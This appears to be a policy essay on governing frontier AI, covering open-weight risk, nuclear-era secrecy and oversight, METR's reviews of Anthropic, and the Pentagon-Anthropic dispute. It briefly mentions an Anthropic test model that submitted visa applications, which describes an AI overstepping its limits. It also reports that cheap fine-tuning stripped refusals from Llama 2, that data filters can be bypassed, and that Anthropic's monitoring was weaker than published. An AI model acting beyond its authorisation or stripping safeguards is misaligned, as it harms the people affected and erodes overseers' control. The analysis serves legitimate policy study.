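The 2024 paper looked at seven kinds of misuse and found that most earlier studies had not properly measured how much risk open models added. The evidence is still uneven, and the clearest documented harm is child abuse imagery. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found more than 20,000 AI-generated images on one dark-web child abuse forum in one month, and judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal. Offenders could make such images on their own computers with freely available models.

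There is much less public evidence about weapons. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen worrying results in trials of how much its models help people with dangerous biology, and that it had blocked possible attempts to misuse the models for bioweapons. Anthropic could see these attempts because the requests passed through its servers. A developer of open-weight models can't see requests made to copies that run on other people's computers, so the lack of known cases involving open models is weak evidence that they are safe.

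The marginal-risk test can understate risk when companies release models in quick succession. If every company compares its model with a rival's latest release, each step looks small while the total risk keeps growing. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version of K3.1 Pro trained without any safety cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks. It would have added less than 5 percentage points to the 85.7% solved by DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, but 57 points to the 33.3% solved by Moonshot's previous model, K3. A government using this test should therefore also set a fixed level of capability that calls for a closer look, whatever is already available.

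### Why nobody can recall a released model

Governments can sometimes recover dangerous material, but nobody can recover model weights once they have been released. In 1994 the United States bought about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan and flew it out of the country. A developer who releases weights can stop offering the download, but people who already have the file can keep it and pass it on. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights online.

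A developer cannot rely on an open-weight model's refusals. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 on extra training that removed most of the refusals from the largest Llama 2 chat model. A developer that later discovers a dangerous ability in such a model can only warn people.

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes two experts who write that "the world of nuclear weapons holds no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability. This is true of weapons, but governments have released nuclear knowledge. At a 1955 conference in Geneva, they presented extensive reactor research, including methods for extracting plutonium from spent fuel. Readers still had to find uranium and build the plants. Biology offers a closer parallel, because in 2005 scientists published the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people.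 But using the sequence takes laboratory skills, while a downloaded model supplies much of the skill itself.

Gibbons thinks the head of an AI company has an alarming amount of power when deciding to release a model, similar to that of the US president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. A ban on open weights would prevent one kind of irreversible decision, but it would leave the same few executives in charge of everything else.

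### Resilience or nonproliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also co-wrote the marginal-risk paper, think governments should spend less effort on keeping AI from spreading. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call that approach nonproliferation and expect it to fail as training gets cheaper and more people learn how to do it. They argue that enforcement would have to become steadily harsher, and that a society that had relied on keeping the technology scarce would be badly prepared when it leaked.

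Some critics of containment prefer resilience, which means strengthening the targets of attacks. A model used to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email filter can check the sender's address, the link and whether thousands of identical messages were sent that morning. Better filters, faster software updates and incident reporting help defend against attackers regardless of which model they use, or whether they use AI at all.

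Biology is the hardest case for this view. The MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt argued in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that many more people may soon be able to start a pandemic. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines almost for free, but a vaccine has to be designed, tested, manufactured and injected. The first thoroughly tested COVID-19 vaccine won approval about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and health organisations now aim for 100 days. If infections double every week, 100 cases become about 2 million in 100 days.

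Good masks, cleaner indoor air and DNA screening work against many pathogens, so resilience in biology does not have to depend on vaccines. Esvelt recommends several such measures. Attackers also often fail. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop, but nobody is known to have fallen ill because the cult had used a harmless vaccine strain, a mistake that a capable AI adviser might have caught. Until the physical defences are in place, a few months' delay is much more valuable in biology than against email fraud.

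*Converging Risks* (2026), a report by the Federation of American Scientists, traces much of the dispute to different expectations of AI. People who expect a powerful but manageable technology emphasise adaptation, while those who expect autonomous systems beyond human control want to contain them early. The federation, a think tank founded by scientists who had built the first atomic bombs, recommends doing both by restricting abilities that favour attackers while building up defences. It adds that resilience is no excuse for ignoring risks that developers could prevent. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, paid for the report, but the advice does not depend on accepting its forecasts.

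### Removing dangerous material from training

Developers might be able to release a model without its most dangerous knowledge. Moonshot tried this with K3.1 Pro by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training. The released model solved 81% of the tasks in the company's exploitation test, compared with 90.5% for the version trained with that material. It failed twice as often, but was still far more capable than K3.

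K3.1 Pro is K3 with a large amount of additional training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. That training would have raised the hacking score by 57 points without the cuts and raised it by 48 with them, so the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement. This is not very surprising, because a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs has already learned much of what an attacker needs.

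Dangerous biology is easier to separate from other knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained language models from scratch after filtering out text about dangerous biology. The filtered models did about as well as ordinary ones on unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models protected only after the main training.

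K3.1 Pro is more than 400 times larger than the models in that experiment, which had 6.9 billion parameters, and a larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology. The filtered models could also use dangerous information included in the question, so an attacker with the right documents, or a model with a search engine, could get around the filter.

Filtering training data has worked less well for models trained on DNA instead of text. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model that predicts and writes genetic sequences, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. James Black and colleagues (2025) gave it extra training on 110 viruses that infect people, and it recovered some of the missing ability. It could then identify which coronavirus mutations evade immunity slightly more accurately than chance, though the extra training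 had not included that virus. Filtering makes misuse harder, and it works best where the dangerous knowledge is specialised and hard to find elsewhere.

### Giving defenders a head start

Another compromise is to give a model to vetted users before anyone else. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026, it said that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Selected companies could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own products. The number of flaws found is a poor measure of how much safer anyone became, because a flaw stays dangerous until users install the fix.

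If open-weight models trail by about four months, the defenders' head start would have run out around August. It may have lasted somewhat longer, because the four-month average covers all abilities, not just hacking. But the Firefox experiment suggests that defenders can shorten their own lead. Once the software's maintainers publish a fix for a flaw that a secret model found, an attacker can use an open-weight model to work backwards from the fix to the flaw. Vetted access therefore needs fast delivery of updates as well as the information sharing that Rosen and Covino recommend.

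Vetting also leaves people out. Some researchers say Anthropic's new limits on cryptography have blocked their ordinary, harmless work. In 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor", in which AI companies would promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their models in good faith and follow disclosure rules. A similar promise could cover cryptographers whose identity and work the company has checked. Without the weights, though, they still could not run experiments like Zou's on the newest models.

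### What METR saw and the public did not

A few outside reviewers now get much deeper access. METR, a California non-profit that tests frontier models, examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October, three of its researchers used the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report to publish a review of its section on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

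Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July. But they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, so someone reading only that version would have been too confident.

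Anthropic could have vetoed that review but did not, and it redacted nothing. It then offered METR better terms. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team from October 15, along with company hardware and workspace, and cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

METR published two more assessments on November 5, based on extensive non-public data. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk had been low, but says the July models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public cannot check much of the reasoning. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found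 most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other AI developers move faster.

One difference between the public and private versions became known. Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private report was just below two, and that the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was accurate, but "about two" would have given readers a better idea of the company's position.

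Anthropic's reason for the redactions makes sense for containment, since a rival would want to know how the company speeds up its research. But METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts might have read it differently. Cotra (2026), who helped examine OpenAI's models after the Hugging Face breach, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of losing control of AI is too young for people to rely on private judgement. Auditors have no settled methods to apply, and researchers cannot develop them without seeing the evidence.

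A second team with the same access could at least show whether METR's conclusions depend on who reviews the evidence. Redactions could also expire, as patent secrecy orders do, and METR has already published a list of the important evidence it could not discuss.

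## Civil oversight of a security-run technology

METR could at least publish a list of the evidence it was unable to discuss. When a security agency writes a similar assessment, outsiders may not even know it exists. If officials took charge of frontier AI, they might protect it better from spies, but their mistakes and abuses would be harder to find.

### How a threat moves a decision

International relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in their 1998 book *Security*. The process begins when a leader tells an audience that something it values, usually the state, faces a threat to its survival. If the audience accepts this, the leader can use measures that people would normally reject, such as secrecy or emergency orders. The audience may be the whole electorate or only a few legislators and generals.

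The threat may be entirely real. The three scholars wanted to know how politics changes once people accept that it exists. They expected decisions to move away from open debate and generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics when possible.

The theory is hard to test because it doesn't specify how many people must agree or how unusual a measure must be. Congress can also debate a secrecy law in public and pass it by an ordinary vote. Particular harms are easier to look for. Secrecy can hide errors, and wide discretion lets officials reward friends and punish critics. People who believe they are in a race may treat any proposal for restraint as helping the other side. These problems need different remedies, since an inspector who finds a hidden error can't thereby persuade a president that a race is less urgent than it looks.

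### The fight over the bomb in 1946

The War Department tried to settle the control of atomic energy quickly. In October 1945 its allies in Congress introduced the May–Johnson bill, and the responsible House committee at first held only one day of hearings on it. The bill would have created a part-time commission, allowed active-duty military officers to sit on it and run its daily work, and imposed long prison terms on anyone who broke its secrecy rules.

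Many Manhattan Project scientists objected and went to Washington to lobby. Senator Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a rival bill for a full-time civilian commission, and President Truman backed it. After news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, senators added a formal liaison committee for the armed forces to the bill and replaced its section on spreading scientific information with one on controlling it. Truman signed the bill that August.

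Securitization theory fits only part of this story. Few threats have looked greater than the atomic bomb, yet the public debate lasted ten months and the army lost on the main issue. However, the resulting law moved most later decisions out of public view.

Civilian control also did little to limit the number of bombs. The American stockpile grew from fewer than 200 weapons in 1949 to more than 18,000 in 1960, and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission built them all. Truman refused to give the armed forces custody of the weapons in 1948, but the military held most of them by the early 1960s.

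### A powerful committee that met in private

The 1946 Act also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house of Congress. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Unlike other joint committees, the committee could send its own bills to both houses. Its members and staff also developed expertise. For most of its existence, it was probably the strongest congressional overseer of any secret programme.

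The best work of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy shows what legislators with security clearances can do. In late 1960 members toured NATO bases in Europe, where they found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft with very little to stop someone from taking them. At one base, a lone American sentry stood guard. The committee described the problem in a secret report to President Kennedy, whereas an open debate could have revealed to thieves which bases were poorly guarded. In 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for nuclear weapons in Europe.

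But the committee held many of its meetings in private and mostly wanted more of everything the commission produced. McMahon, who chaired it from 1949, pressed for the hydrogen bomb. In 1953 its former staff director, William Borden, wrote a letter accusing Oppenheimer of being a Soviet agent, which led to Oppenheimer's security hearing. The committee also promoted nuclear power while overseeing its safety. Congress split up the commission in 1974, partly because it had the same conflict of interest, and abolished the committee in 1977.

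Experts outside government could have similar conflicts. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026) describes a new history by Benjamin Wilson of Harvard, who found that Cold War scientists advised the government and campaigned for arms control in public while working privately for weapons-makers. Few independent AI experts have access to the best models, so an agency may also have to get advice from people with a stake in the answer.

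### The radiation experiments

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the bomb programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body handles it. Most of the patients did not know what they had received. In April 1947, three months after civilians took over the programme, an Army colonel on the new commission's staff told officials to classify documents about human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", without claiming that the documents would help an enemy.

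The full extent of the government's radiation experiments on people stayed secret for decades, even after parts of it came out. A House subcommittee led by Edward Markey published a report on the experiments in 1986, but few people paid attention. In 1993 the journalist Eileen Welsome identified several of the plutonium patients by name in the *Albuquerque Tribune*. President Clinton then appointed an advisory committee, which got access to classified files. Its 1995 report found that the government had sponsored about 4,000 experiments between 1944 and 1974.

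Most of these experiments used small doses that probably hurt nobody, and many were never secret. Researchers published their work on boys at a state school in Massachusetts who had eaten breakfast cereal containing radioactive tracers. Medical ethics were weak at the time, and openness did not protect the boys. Secrecy mattered most after the experiments, because it kept the plutonium patients and their families from complaining or suing.

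A company or agency could make the same choice about an AI test that harmed outsiders. People who never notice a break-in, like two of the victims in Anthropic's 2026 cases, have no reason to ask for the records.

### What the Moynihan Commission found

Congress created a commission on government secrecy in 1994, with Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York as chairman. In a unanimous 1997 report, its members from both parties described secrecy as a form of regulation. Unlike a business, which knows the safety rules it must follow, a citizen cannot know what information an official has withheld.

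The commission found that officials had many reasons to classify a document and almost none to leave it open, since nobody lost a job for classifying too much. It estimated that agencies still held about 1.5 billion pages of classified records more than 25 years old. It also argued that excessive secrecy makes real secrets less safe, because people stop taking classification seriously.

Moynihan's essay in the report drew on Venona, the American project that decoded Soviet intelligence telegrams and helped expose Klaus Fuchs. He argued that the Army had kept the project from Truman, and that Truman therefore dismissed some well-founded warnings about Soviet spies. Historians still disagree about how much Truman knew.

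The commission's main proposal was a law setting the principles for classifying information, instead of leaving them to each president. Congress never passed it, but in 2009 President Obama created a national declassification centre, which the commission had also proposed. AI agencies would have the same incentives to classify too much unless Congress changed them, and AI companies have commercial reasons to support that secrecy.

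### Is another Manhattan Project a good idea?

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to advanced AI. It wanted the government to give leading AI and data centre companies long-term contracts and priority access to supplies. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, argued that the countries that exploit rapid technological change first can shift the balance of power. Gibbons notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

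If a rival could gain a lasting advantage by reaching some capability first, markets might underinvest in reaching it and would probably underinvest in security, so the commission's case does not depend on seeing AI as a weapon. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes a similar urgency but adds that a national project would concentrate power in unprecedented ways and need strong oversight.

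Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and that analysts have paid too little attention to three parts of the comparison, including the Manhattan Project framing. Gibbons wants the government to have space and time to deal with the many threats from advanced AI. A programme built mainly to race would leave less of both. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, similarly argues that treating AI like a sudden nuclear attack risks repeating the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

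The Manhattan Project also shows that a race can continue after the reason for it has gone. American and British scientists began the project because they feared a German bomb. By late 1944, captured papers showed that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the work continued. Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos soon afterwards, is the only scientist known to have quit on moral grounds.

After the war, fear of the Soviet Union weakened the case for restraint. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, and a majority of the commissioners agreed with them. Truman approved the bomb three months later, after a meeting of about seven minutes, and the public had almost no part in the decision. He reportedly asked whether the Russians could build one, and his advisers said yes. Soviet scientists were already working on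 it.

Politicians can also be wrong about the race itself. In the 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. President Eisenhower had spy-plane photographs that cast doubt on it, but he kept them secret, which protected the source and left voters with the wrong idea. By September 1961, satellites had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles ready to fire, far fewer than the United States.

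Chinese AI companies publish many of their models, so outsiders can measure how far behind those models are. They know less about what Chinese laboratories have not released. If both governments moved their best AI work into secret projects, each would have to guess at the other's progress, much as they did with missiles.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Dario Amodei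 three days to accept the language, and Anthropic refused.

Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk on March 3, and the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Such labels are meant to keep out suppliers who might sabotage government systems. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this chronology from the appeals court's opinion.

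The government and Anthropic each had a serious argument about who should decide. The government held that elected leaders and the military chain of command should choose among lawful uses of a weapon or tool, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Anthropic had asked for assurances on two uses that it thought went too far. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the government refused any restrictions and that Anthropic accused it of punishing a company for disagreeing.

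The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from someone else. Instead it used a rarely invoked security law, as the Yale Journal on Regulation points out. The supply chain risk label also affected other companies, because defence contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work. Its reach was narrower than it first looked. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, on a law firm's website, reports that government lawyers told the court contractors could still use Claude for other customers.

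Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts:

| | San Francisco trial court | Washington appeals court |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose sabotage the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | Blocked the label in late March | Left the label in place in April |
| Main ruling | August: unconstitutional retaliation | September 25: label upheld, 2–1 |

The San Francisco judge doubted that officials feared sabotage. The officials had considered using emergency production powers on Anthropic, which would have implied that the company was essential to national security. They also kept negotiating a contract with it right after applying the label, and later discussed work with its Mythos model. The judge found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair process before applying the label.

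The judges in Washington deferred more to the government. In April they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war, MeriTalk reported. At the later hearing they asked about the "black box" nature of Anthropic's technology. In September the majority held that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

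That reasoning could cover many suppliers, since almost every AI company updates its models. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA complains that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what might count as a risk. CCIA is a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, both investors in Anthropic, but the worry is reasonable. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

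The two decisions concern different laws, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but they treat official discretion differently. One court asked why officials had acted, while the other mainly asked whether they had enough grounds. If judges take the second approach whenever officials cite a war, a company that annoys the government will need very strong evidence of bad faith to win. The dispute was still going on in June, when the Commerce Department's letter took two of Anthropic's models offline.

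Congress had allowed suppliers to go directly to court. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company has 60 days after the notice to petition the appeals court. Anthropic did so within a week. The court's main ruling came 206 days after Hegseth's decision, about three weeks after September 2, when the department's 180-day deadline for removing Claude would have passed.

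### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the task force on social media on October 4, 2026. Its job is to coordinate federal work on AI so that the United States keeps its lead, and to protect the interests of all Americans. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is in charge. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

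The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that the announcement listed no powers, specific actions or oversight arrangements. The group adopted a charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group asked the president's council of science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

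The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force sounded more like regulators than advisers when they warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late reports or inadequate fixes (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The warning was based on a voluntary accord that AI executives had signed in September, which Trump called "morally binding". No new laws or rules were discussed at the first meeting. The force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is building a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

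The reporting system fills a gap, but Anthropic would be reporting its own failures to a senior official of the department it is fighting in court. Anthropic may report less than it should, or the Pentagon may use the reports in the dispute. It would be better to send them to a civilian office that does not buy AI.

Nobody outside the White House clearly oversees the task force. Congress did not create it, so no law sets its duties or requires it to report to a committee. Legislators can question its leaders about their ordinary jobs. The federal law on advisory committees normally requires open meetings, but exempts groups made up entirely of government officials. The science advisers include outsiders, so that law covers them, but they can close meetings to discuss secrets. Their report may therefore be the most open part of the process.

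In November, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked Clayton for a concrete plan. Their letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), called for measurable milestones, a job for each agency, and a list of the powers and money required. They wanted the civilian National Institute of Standards and Technology to lead on security standards for AI agents. They also proposed a national effort to find and fix software flaws with AI, because organisations can take weeks or months to install a fix. They were still asking for these basics six weeks after the announcement, which suggests that Congress knew little.

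### Who holds private companies to account?

Keeping security agencies out would leave decisions about frontier models with a few executives. Voters cannot remove these executives, freedom of information laws do not apply to them, and their boards have a legal interest in the company's success. OpenAI itself argues in its June blueprint that no single company should decide the pace of AI. Customers can leave a company they distrust, but a stolen or misused model may harm people who were never customers.

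Government control would not necessarily spread power over AI more widely. *America's Superintelligence Project* calls for something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no one person or group can use superintelligence unchecked. But the American president alone can order a nuclear launch. Gibbons notes that some members of Congress want to change this for first use, and that some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree. An AI law could follow those countries instead and require two separate officials to approve a dangerous use of a model.

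Security agencies know things that ordinary regulators and companies do not, such as which foreign groups are trying to steal models and how those groups operate. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that testing a model for help with chemical or biological weapons may require classified data. In an interview for the Hoover Institution, the historian Philip Zelikow argues that government must secretly explore the worst things an enemy could do with AI, to prepare defences. Companies should not be doing some of that research.

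Zelikow also describes the main weakness in this argument, which is that private companies have the best AI skills. An intelligence agency may know a lot about hackers but little about why a model ignores its instructions, so it would depend on the companies it was supposed to control.

The security expertise can also come from a civilian agency rather than the armed forces or a spy agency. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which tests Anthropic's models for nuclear risks, is part of the Energy Department. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology warns, in a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, that sharing classified intelligence for model testing needs clearances and agreements that barely exist in usable form. Setting these up may be harder than collecting the intelligence. The work is tedious, but it would let a civilian agency use the intelligence without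 putting spy agencies in charge.

### Checks on secret power

American experience with nuclear secrets and intelligence offers examples of each check that people now propose for AI:

| Check | Where it worked | Where it failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civilian lead agency | Kept bombs in civilian custody in 1948 | Concealed the plutonium injections |
| Public standard, secret annex | Nuclear plants know the rules, but attackers do not learn the details | From 2006 a secret reading of a public law let the NSA collect Americans' phone records in bulk |
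| Cleared legislators | The Joint Committee's visit led to coded locks on bombs | Senators who objected to the phone programme could not describe it to voters |
| Cleared judges | In 2011 the surveillance court found part of an NSA programme unconstitutional | The same court approved four flawed requests to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser |
| Inspectors general | In 2019 one found 17 serious errors and omissions in those four requests | President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors in January 2025; a judge found this unlawful but did not reinstate them |
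| Whistleblower channels | A 2019 complaint about Trump's call with Ukraine's president reached Congress | Thomas Drake complained internally about the NSA, later spoke to a reporter, and faced spying charges that prosecutors eventually dropped |
| Appeal to a court | In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled on the Pentagon Papers 15 days after the first order against publication | Anthropic waited 206 days |
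| Expiry dates | The phone records law lapsed in 2015, and Congress ended bulk collection | Presidents have kept renewing an emergency over Iran declared in 1979 |

A civilian lead agency is worth having, but it needs other checks, since the Commerce Department, which sent the June letter, is itself civilian. Khan argues that an agency that writes its rules through public notice and comment is harder for companies or politicians to capture. OpenAI's blueprint would give Commerce's testing office the main role but no power to block a release, so the office's findings would matter only if someone else acted on them.

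The phone records case shows the risk of secret annexes. Americans could read the law, but not the court's interpretation of it, and in 2015 an appeals court held that the law had never authorised the programme. For AI, the public standard should specify which abilities make a model dangerous and what a developer must then do. Only test questions and attack details need to stay secret, but under the June order the threshold is classified. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* notes that participating developers can ask in advance whether a model is likely to meet the threshold, which helps them but not the public.

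Judges make better decisions when they hear from both sides. The surveillance court normally hears only from the government, and it took an inspector general with access to the files to find the errors about Page. Since 2015 the court has been able to call on outside lawyers with clearances. AI cases would also need cleared technical experts. Miller Center's *Losing public law values* points out that when security agencies use AI, power shifts from their lawyers to their engineers, and it becomes harder to tell who is responsible for an error. A judge who cannot question the engineers would mostly have to trust the agency.

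CSET wants a secure line for AI employees to tell the government when a company breaks its promises or endangers national security, with protection from retaliation. It suggests that the Commerce Department's testing office or export bureau receive the reports. That would suit complaints about companies, but an employee who thought the June letter was an abuse could hardly report it to the bureau responsible for it. A second line should therefore lead to an inspector general and also to cleared members of Congress from both parties, since the president can remove an inspector general but not a member of Congress.

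A right to appeal should come with deadlines for the court as well as the company. The Pentagon Papers case shows that judges can settle a national security dispute within weeks when they choose to. Rasser's proposal sets deadlines for officials. Congress could also require judges to issue a first ruling on an emergency AI order within, say, 30 days.

An expiry date achieves little if the official who holds the power can renew it alone, which is how the Iran emergency has lasted so long. The phone records law, by contrast, could be renewed only by another vote in Congress. Legislators could not vote on every order about an AI model, but a judge could approve each renewal after hearing from the company.

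None of these checks directly addresses the fear of losing a race, but better public evidence might. Intelligence agencies could publish a yearly estimate of how far foreign models lag behind American ones, with the sources removed and the range of disagreement left in. Eisenhower could have done something similar in 1960. Officials could still argue for speed, but voters could check whether the rival was as close as officials claimed.
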